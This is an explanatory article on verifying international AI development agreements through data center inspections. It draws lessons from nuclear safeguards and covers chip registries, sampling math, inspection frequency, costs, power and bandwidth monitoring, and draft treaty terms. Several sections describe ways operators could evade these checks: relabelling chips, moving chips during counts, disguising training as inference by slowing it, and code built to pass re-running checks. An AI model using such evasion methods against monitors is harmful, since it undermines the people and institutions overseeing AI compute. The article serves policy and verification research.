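# On-site data center inspections for verifying international AI agreements

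## Nuclear inspections as the model, and Baker's 2023 study

On-site data center inspections are a proposed way to check whether states comply with an international agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would enter the buildings that house the largest AI computers, count the processors, look for signs of tampering and try to determine what the computers are doing. A state that holds back its own AI work while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if it had signed nothing, so each side wants proof that the other is complying. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak checks also make cheating more likely, because a state that suspects undetected cheating elsewhere has a motive to cheat first.

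AI development needs algorithms, data and computing power, and only computing power depends on objects that an inspector can count. Training is the process that makes or changes a model, and for a large model it takes thousands of AI chips, which are specialized processors such as Nvidia's H100. Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM on about 6,000 chips for two months. Inference, the running of a finished model, can use the same hardware, so inspectors cannot tell from a count alone what the chips are used for. Proposals often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, so that chips of different speeds can be added into a single total. They often measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

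Under such an agreement, each state would record the identifiers, owners and locations of its chips in a chip registry. The sites it reports and opens to inspectors are its declared facilities. A state could cheat by diversion, which means secretly moving declared chips to an unmonitored place, or by running a site it never declared.

No international inspectorate for AI exists. In July 2026, China Daily reported that an agreement on a global AI organization had been signed (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, describes verification mechanisms of varying maturity that need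 more research and testing.

Proposals for AI inspections draw on nuclear arms control, where states have more than fifty years of experience. Baker's 2023 study is the main attempt to work out what that experience implies for AI. Baker, then at Stanford University, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

### How the IAEA checks a state's accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's system of checks, called "safeguards". The agency tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb.

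A state begins by reporting its nuclear facilities and requiring their operators to keep accounts of the material inside. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the reports as including a complete, itemized inventory of the material's type, quantity, form and location. Baker points out that a dishonest state has to tell a far more detailed lie when it reports site by site than when it reports a national total, and a single visit can expose that lie.

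Inspectors then check the accounts on site in routine inspections, typically every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The agency sets the interval so that it would notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. It also visits at random times, and the standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice.

Much of the inspectors' work is simple. They count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a state that has taken a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one that has taken a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting that a "significant quantity" is missing. This is roughly enough for one weapon, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg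 of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could be made with between an eighth and a half of those amounts.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody opened the store, the last count still holds, so inspectors don't have to repeat it. Continuous monitoring includes these tools as well as sensors and resident inspectors. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared plans, during and after construction, partly to find hidden rooms. The agency calls this design information verification.

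When the agency finds a discrepancy in the numbers, it asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements or requests extra access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if it cannot verify compliance. In practice, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence. Other states then decide how to respond. The whole verification operation had a budget of about $150 million in 2022.

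### Declared sites and the rest of the country

All of this takes place under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons. Its weakness is that it concentrates on sites the state has declared. The agency may in theory request a special inspection elsewhere, but by custom it does so only when it has credible evidence of a violation, and such requests have been rare.

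The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in the 1990s, requires a state to report more and gives inspectors more access. The state must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as manufacturing centrifuges. Inspectors can visit a broad range of nuclear-related places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. A visit based on suspicion, including one to an undeclared site, is a challenge inspection, though the IAEA calls it "complementary access".

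The agency still needs to know where to look. Baker finds that it has depended mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites, and that it has no comparably thorough process of its own for finding secret sites.

Many states have never adopted the protocol, and governments still face the choice of whether to do so. A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, nonetheless called the terms "very satisfactory", as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. Short notice makes a cover-up harder at a known site, but it doesn't help inspectors find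 unknown ones.

### American and Soviet inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance without the IAEA, and for a long time without on-site inspections. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the two countries wanted to ban all nuclear tests in the early 1960s but could not agree on the number of inspections. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban that each could monitor from a distance. For the SALT I agreements of 1972, the Soviets rejected inspections as an opening for espionage, and both sides relied on national technical means, which are a country's own satellites and other remote surveillance tools.

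On-site visits came with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and continued under START I and New START, which limited long-range weapons. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers with their locations, and each could check the other's list through a fixed annual quota of inspections, which ranged from 10 to 28. The sides negotiated the number of visits, whereas the IAEA bases the intervals between its inspections on how long a state would need to build a bomb. Inspectors again mostly counted and measured, and they saw only declared sites.

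The arrangement went further at three missile assembly plants, where thirty monitors lived beside each plant and watched its perimeter around the clock without going in. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through designated gates, where the monitors could measure it or X-ray it. The New START negotiators dropped this system, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It would also be awkward to apply to AI, because a chip, unlike a missile, is small enough to carry out in a briefcase.

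These bilateral treaties had the most demanding checks of the 31 arms control agreements that Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored in *Trust but Quantify*. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect such features as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. START I came first with 58.7, ahead of New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7), while the Biological Weapons Convention got 18.8. The exact figures matter little because they depend on weights that the researchers chose. The researchers attribute the strong bilateral inspections to two rivals having equal incentives and equal ability to demand them, and they found that multilateral talks produced weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. If that holds for AI, an agreement between the United States and China has better precedents than one among a hundred states.

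### The track record

Nuclear inspections have a very good record at declared sites. As far as the public knows, no state has diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, and no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since North Korea announced its withdrawal first. Some of this was luck. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to divert uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but gave up when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment the plan required.

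Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. It came close to building a bomb, and the rest of the world found out only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, without the International Atomic Energy Agency noticing.

Baker reports several explanations for this large gap, though the experts who offer them cite little evidence. The negotiators reportedly assumed that intelligence services would find secret plants, that most states could not master the whole fuel cycle, and that nobody would accept inspectors who could go wherever they chose. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program discredited the reliance on intelligence and made wider access politically possible, and the Additional Protocol followed.

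The protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. Baker finds one state, Iran, that pursued undeclared nuclear work while applying the protocol. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found man-made uranium particles at each. The checks can also be slow. For 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force for undeclared activity.

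The American-Soviet record also contains little known cheating, but it is limited evidence that inspections work. Neither side is widely believed to have kept forces far above the limits, perhaps because inspections deterred cheating or because neither was strongly tempted to cheat. The one serious allegation of secret cheating under the three inspected treaties came 26 years into the INF Treaty, when the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile.

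Baker acknowledges that any such tally would miss a perfectly hidden program. Such omissions are less likely because states that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige have reason to reveal them eventually, and new governments often disclose what their predecessors hid. Neither reason applies to programs that failed quietly or are still running.

Inspections have failed in a different way since 2023, with Iran keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for, and the agency's only inspections in the country in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors have never visited one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They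 were due there the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A record of counts, seals and footage loses its value once it is interrupted, so nobody outside Iran can now say whether Baker's finding of no diversion still holds for this stock.

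New START inspections have also ended. The United States and Russia suspended them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired in February 2026, which left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. In both cases the inspectors lost their access, and better measurement would not have prevented this.

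### Baker's conclusion for AI

Baker draws "qualified optimism" from the nuclear history about one kind of AI agreement, which would regulate development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips and use mechanisms in the chips to help verify compliance. One such mechanism would be a tamper-evident log of a chip's activity. Baker reviews the main objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations and counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear system faced an equal or greater one, won adoption anyway and worked.

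Secrecy concerns pass this test, since the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their missile bases and, with precautions, let each other's inspectors near sensitive designs. Direct costs also pass, since Baker roughly estimates that chip inspections would cost less than the IAEA's inspections or about as much. The legal and cultural barriers pass too. But all three conclusions assume preparations that nobody had made in 2023.

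Baker's 2023 study recommends two kinds of preparation. First, engineers must develop affordable hardware checks that protect private data and create no new security holes. (A later proposal with the same aim is the mutually trusted data center, a facility that both sides trust to re-run sensitive workloads without leaking them.) Second, states should build a limited inspection system early and give it powers that can grow.

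Nuclear history supports the institutional advice well. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, and unannounced inspections would once have seemed "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty", according to an official history. In the 1990s, changes that the agency could adopt by majority vote spread quickly, while those that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI agreement that let inspectors adopt new tools without a new treaty would avoid some of that delay.

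The history offers no such support for the technical condition. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to checks on software or computer hardware, and relies instead on early research suggesting that such checks may be feasible. The optimism therefore depends on whether they can be made to work.

### Where the analogy fails

Uranium enrichment leaves distinctive particles, which allowed inspectors to catch Iran at sites where the work had already stopped or moved. Chips leave no comparable trace, so if an operator removes ten thousand processors from a room before inspectors arrive, swabbing the walls will not reveal that they were there.

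The use of AI chips is also harder to verify than the use of uranium. Laboratory analysis can show how far a uranium sample has been enriched, but AI chips are general-purpose, and one that trains a forbidden model may look exactly like one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors may therefore have to reach a judgment from limited access to code, hardware or models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that arms control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This objection applies to judgments about what a model can do, but much less to counting chips, which is a physical measurement.

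Some differences make AI agreements easier to verify than nuclear ones. Far fewer places make advanced chips than mine or process uranium, so new supply is easier to monitor. Baker does not settle how much equipment inspectors would have to examine or how much secret information they would need to see.

The most important difference may be political. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them the danger. Some of the risks from AI are still speculative, so Baker expected states to accept less cost and intrusion from AI checks. Wan and colleagues likewise think reporting duties could carry over to AI, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to justify. Concern has grown since 2023, but there is still no agreement on the remedy. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi urged the United States and China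 to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

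## Counting and checking chips at a declared data center

Inspectors need to know which chips should be in a data center before they can tell whether any are missing, so the state first has to file its chip registry. An appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how inspectors could then check the registry on site. Baker presents this system to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could handle most of the verification, not as a policy recommendation.

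Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a similar routine the "low-tech" way to locate chips. They thought the high-tech alternative, a chip that reports its own location, was at least two years away. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the work says states could begin physical inspections "almost immediately" with current technology.

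### What the state declares

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by another MIRI team, sets out registry rules in treaty language. The rules cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered.

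Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to bring these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register to the agreement's technical body. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". The state would update it at least every 90 days. It would also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay under the same rules until the body certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by saying they had failed and been scrapped.

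Other rules would make the inspectors' work easier. One might require that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. States would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, and would have to combine sites if there were too many to monitor.

Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This would suit an inspectorate that was still hiring, but it would give states more time to hide their smaller clusters.

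The words "where available" leave a gap in the draft. If a chip has no usable identifier, inspectors can count it but cannot tell whether it is the chip the state declared.

### The visit

Baker describes separate inspections for diversion, undeclared chips and tampering, but suggests that combining them may be most efficient. Inspectors would often arrive at short notice and at random times.

Inspectors would first check whether chips have been diverted from the site. They would pick a random sample of identifiers from the site's registry entries, and the operator would give them access to those chips so they could confirm that each one is present. An operator might claim to have just shipped the requested chips elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them.

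This check is reliable only if the chips' identifiers are hard to fake. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. A state could remove a real chip and put its number on a cheaper one. They prefer a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, or a physical feature that manufacturers cannot reproduce. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear whether a state with physical access could extract the key.

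Inspectors can use the same kind of sample to look for tampering, which matters if the agreement relies on features built into the chips, such as a log of their activity. The difficulty depends on the chip's design, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be easy if the chips come with good tamper-evident seals or packaging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard for such hardware, as for the IAEA, is tamper evidence rather than absolute protection against tampering. This makes sense for an inspection system, because inspectors only need to detect that someone has opened a chip, not prevent it.

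To find undeclared chips, inspectors start from the building instead of the registry. They count the chips in the server rooms and look up the identifiers of some of them in the registry. They search rooms that supposedly hold no chips, both by eye and with equipment that can detect chips. They also compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes. Between visits, cameras and microphones could detect construction inside the building, and satellites could detect it outside.

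While others count and check the chips, some inspectors have to watch the doors. Otherwise, staff could move undeclared chips out of a room just before the count and into one the inspectors had already finished. Baker proposes that inspectors examine anything that leaves the building or a room they have not yet searched.

Scher and Thiergart add a check on electricity use. Inspectors would work out how much power the declared chips should draw and compare this with what the data center uses. A large excess could mean hidden chips. The method is much less useful where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, because the expected power draw becomes too uncertain.

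Before leaving, the inspectors service their cameras. Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own and point them at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as the IAEA does. Joint monitoring of the exits would continue after the visit.

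Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both the registry and the identity and count checks as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that designing and implementing them would take less than a year. They also rate monitoring the exits as "High", with an estimate of less than two years. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, which they call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

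One estimate is that secure chip identities will take one to three years and tamper-evident chips one to five. An inspectorate that started within a year would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary serial numbers, seals and cameras for many chips.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip to notice that many are missing. Suppose that a registry lists N chips and that M of them have gone. A chip picked at random is still there with probability 1 − M/N, so the probability that k independent picks all find their chip is (1 − M/N)^k. Inspectors who want to detect the diversion with probability p need enough picks to bring this figure down to 1 − p. Baker solves for the number of picks and multiplies it by the number of inspection rounds in a year:

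n = F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

- n is the number of chips to examine in a year.
- F is the number of inspection rounds in a year.
- p is the desired probability of detection.
- M is the number of missing or altered chips that would amount to a serious violation.
- N is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw the sample.

If 1,000 chips are missing from a registry of 100,000, inspectors need to check about 230 in one inspection round to have a 90% chance of detecting the shortfall. If only 100 are missing, they need to check about 2,300. The number of checks depends on the share of chips that are missing, so 230 would also be enough if 100 were missing from a registry of 10,000. The formula slightly overstates the number needed because it is based on sampling in which the same chip can be drawn twice.

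These figures assume that inspectors choose chips at random and that the operator does not learn which ones early enough to prepare. They also assume that identifiers are hard to forge and that the operator cannot swap chips during the visit, for instance by showing one chip twice under different numbers.

If a state diverts whole servers of eight chips, an inspector who opens one server and reads all eight identifiers learns little more than from reading one, so those readings should not count as eight independent checks.

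Inspectors draw their sample from the registry, so sampling cannot reveal chips that the state never registered, however many chips they check. The search of the building can find unregistered chips if they are at the declared site. If they are somewhere else, inspectors need other evidence, such as records from the chip supply chain.

### How often to inspect

If data center inspectors followed the IAEA's logic, the interval between visits would depend on how quickly a state could finish a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They calculate that 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP.

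They use this figure to justify the 16-chip threshold and do not apply it to diversion, but it can be scaled in proportion to the number of chips. The table scales it for the proposed limit and for one a hundred times looser. The times exclude moving, reinstalling and connecting the chips, so a real violation would take longer.

| Diverted H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Checks per round, with 100,000 registered chips and 90% detection |
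|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | about 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | about 230 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | about 22 |

A state with 10,000 diverted chips would need more than three months to reach the looser limit, so inspectors visiting every three months would arrive before it finished. The same state would reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in only 28 hours. Monthly visits could easily miss this, and the standard IAEA notice of 24 hours would take up most of that time.

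Inspectors could use small, frequent samples to detect both large and small diversions. If they checked 22 of a data center's 100,000 chips every 28 hours, they would have about a 90% chance in each round of detecting that chips were missing if 10,000 were gone. Over 117 days, they would make about 2,200 checks, nearly enough to detect a diversion of 100 chips with the same probability. This comes to about 7,000 checks a year, compared with about 70 under the looser limit.

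Daily checks require inspectors who live nearby, unless cameras and exit controls are reliable enough to replace most of the checks. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft requires states to allow "continuous on-site verification", which could include both inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Periodic visits alone would be enough only for a much looser agreement.

### What it would cost

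Baker based his favorable cost estimate on three comparisons with the IAEA, treating any figure less than ten times the IAEA's as "roughly similar". He called the calculations "extremely rough". Some of his assumptions now look generous and others too lenient.

The first comparison is the number of visits. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, most of which presumably had no advanced AI chips. More recent figures still support Baker. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, the data graphics site Voronoi counts 496 major AI clusters in the ten leading countries. As a rough guide, these figures suggest that an inspectorate as busy as the IAEA could visit each cluster about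 six times a year.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors would deal with the same few operators at most large sites. The 16-chip threshold would add many smaller sites unless states consolidated them.

For the second comparison, Baker estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during inventories and checks 25,000 seals. He assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. Baker judged this acceptable relative to the size of the world economy, which would have to be much larger than it is today to support so many chips.

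The assumed number of chips was far above today's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different, but this makes little difference to the number of checks needed, because if each chip is four times as fast, a state has a quarter as many and needs to divert a quarter as many. If the violation to be detected is 10,000 missing H100-equivalents, about 3,500 checks per round would be enough for all the chips in the world.

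But Baker also assumed a very large violation. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. To enforce that limit by sampling alone, inspectors would have to check about 7% of all chips each year, or roughly a million, which is about six times Baker's estimate for the IAEA. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would need only about 11,000 checks.

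The total is also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity alone rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The number of checks rises in proportion to the world's capacity.

The third comparison is lost output. Baker assumed that each nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, which comes to 0.002% of world output. For AI, he assumed that checking one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced everything in the world economy. The second assumption deliberately exaggerates the loss, which still came to only 0.006%. The loss would be higher if inspectors also had to interrupt production at chip factories.

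This result again depends on how large a violation inspectors are looking for. With the 10^24 limit, 7,000 checks a year at a site with 100,000 chips would take about 2% of its capacity offline if each check stopped 100 chips for a day. By comparison, a nuclear plant that loses two days a year loses about 0.5% of its capacity. Reading an identifier should take much less than a day, so most of the loss would come from tampering checks that require staff to switch off a server and open it.

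### Finding the inspectors

Stationing resident inspectors at data centers would take far more inspector time than periodic visits. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Keeping two at each of the 496 clusters would require about 1,000 inspectors on duty every day, or about 360,000 inspector-days a year, 26 times the IAEA's total. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, has about 100 inspectors.

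Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They argue that arms control has mostly recruited from fields with few well-paid private jobs, whereas AI inspectors would have skills that the industry also wants. The OPCW also drives away experienced staff by limiting inspectors to seven years of service. AI inspectors would also need regular retraining, because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months.

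Money is probably the smaller part of this problem. A thousand inspectors would cost up to $130 million a year at current pay rates, or $500 million at the lowest engineer's salary, while AI companies and their suppliers spend tens of billions of dollars on chips every quarter. A technician can learn to read identifiers, inspect seals and compare a room with a floor plan, so the pay gap matters much less for this work than for judging what the chips are computing.

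## Checking what the chips are used for, and protecting secrets

A data center can pass every chip count and still violate an agreement, because training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic. To check what the chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips did and inspectors confirm as many of the declarations as they can. The site passes if the computing time that remains unexplained is less than a forbidden training run would need.

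How much of the chips' computation inspectors must account for depends on the agreement's limit on the size of a run. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in their draft agreement, inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of this. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, about 61% would be enough.

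Even honest accounts may be less exact than that. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25. In this example, from Scher and Thiergart, the discrepancy alone is five times the draft's limit.

Inspectors with access to the building have several ways to confirm a declaration. The estimates in the table are Scher and Thiergart's, from 2024.

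| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network measurements | The pattern of electricity use and data traffic | Model, data and, after a first look, code | Under 2 years |
| Bandwidth limits | That groups of chips cannot exchange data quickly | Everything the chips compute | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-running | Whether samples of declared work are genuine | Model, data and code, if the trusted data center is secure | 1–5 years |
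| Switching chips off | That the chips are idle | Everything stored on the site | Under 1 year |
| Reading the code | What the operator says it is running | Very little | No major research needed |

### Power and network measurements

During training, chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a meter for a whole facility would record at 20 readings a second. In the model, training produces a regular oscillation in the readings and inference does not. This result depends on how the researchers modeled inference, and real customer traffic may be harder to distinguish from training.

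An operator who knows about the test can also try to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could make training look like inference by running it about 20% slower, which it could easily tolerate. Researchers have started to record such attempts. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings of the power use of an Nvidia H200 chip, each five seconds long. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the operator hides episodes of training inside a declared inference service. Detecting evasion would be harder still in a building with thousands of chips and the backing of a determined government.

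Temporary access to the code could make these measurements more reliable. The operator would run its usual permitted workloads while inspectors read the code and recorded the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, inspectors would compare new measurements with the recorded ones and read the code again only if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that they are reading the code the chips are running, and that every major software change would require another reading.

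### Limits on bandwidth

Inspectors would also have less to check if a data center's network made large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the numbers used to update each copy of the model. Inference on text needs much less communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment, and use cameras to see whether anyone added a connection.

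Exchanging gradients takes far more traffic than sending text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full set of gradients is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, and 10,000 such exchanges would take 130 days. The same connection could carry about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of text per second, far more than 128 chips are likely to produce.

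This method uses existing equipment and reveals almost nothing about the operator's work. But it would slow some permitted services, such as those that handle images or video, and new ways of training across slow connections could weaken it. It also works better for enforcing a loose limit than a strict one. A single pod of 128 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three months without exchanging data with other pods, so enforcing the draft's limit would require smaller pods or additional checks.

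### Re-running declared work

For partial re-running, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings, random seed and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors choose some of the stretches between checkpoints, and a mutually trusted data center repeats the training for each one. It reports only whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If 1% of the stretches are false, checking about 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one.

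A match supports the operator's account of the run but does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors still need the compute accounting. An operator might also write code that passes the test while doing other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such code as an unsolved research problem. Inference is also difficult to check because the same model can produce slightly different results from the same input.

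The trusted data center does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". It would handle a model's code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In a tense AI race, both could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

### Switching chips off, and access instead of technology

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at monitored sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors can confirm the shutdown from the site's electricity use, provided they also check the backup generators. Cutting the power also stops any useful work the chips were doing and turns off any other computers on the same supply.

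Inspectors could instead read the code. Scher and Thiergart use this example to argue that access can make up for immature technology, since a state that opens its code to inspectors does not have to wait years for a secure trusted data center. They concede that verifying the absence of a large training run "appears difficult" overall.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because states would have to give the most access at the beginning, when they trust each other least. A hurried agreement would rely on its most intrusive methods in its first years.

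### The most intrusive proposal

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows what such an agreement might require. Article IV bans most training runs above 10^24 FLOP and doesn't restrict those below 10^22 FLOP. Before a run between the two limits, the state must report all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

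The agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run, including the finished model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It also shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. These rules apply in every member state, so a company in France or India would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model.

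Article VII covers the use of chips in all declared clusters. It allows every method described above, and devices that would let the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, disable chips remotely. If the technical body cannot be sure enough what some chips are doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off.

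This places the burden of proof on the operator. If verification tools are weak, a state loses the use of its data centers, which gives it good reason to pay for better tools but also not to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues expected that, with 2025 technology, operators would probably have to choose between continuous on-site monitoring and a shutdown.

The draft offers less on inference. It acknowledges that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. It treats the problem as manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since then. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a blog post by a company building verification tools, includes internal AI research among the uses a verifier might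 want to check.

### Less revealing schemes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers for verifying compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

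Small trusted clusters would compare the recordings from the taps and sensors with the operator's declarations, so inspectors would not have to see the raw data. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but Baker and his colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their plan also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so the plan does not aim to enforce a limit as strict as MIRI's.

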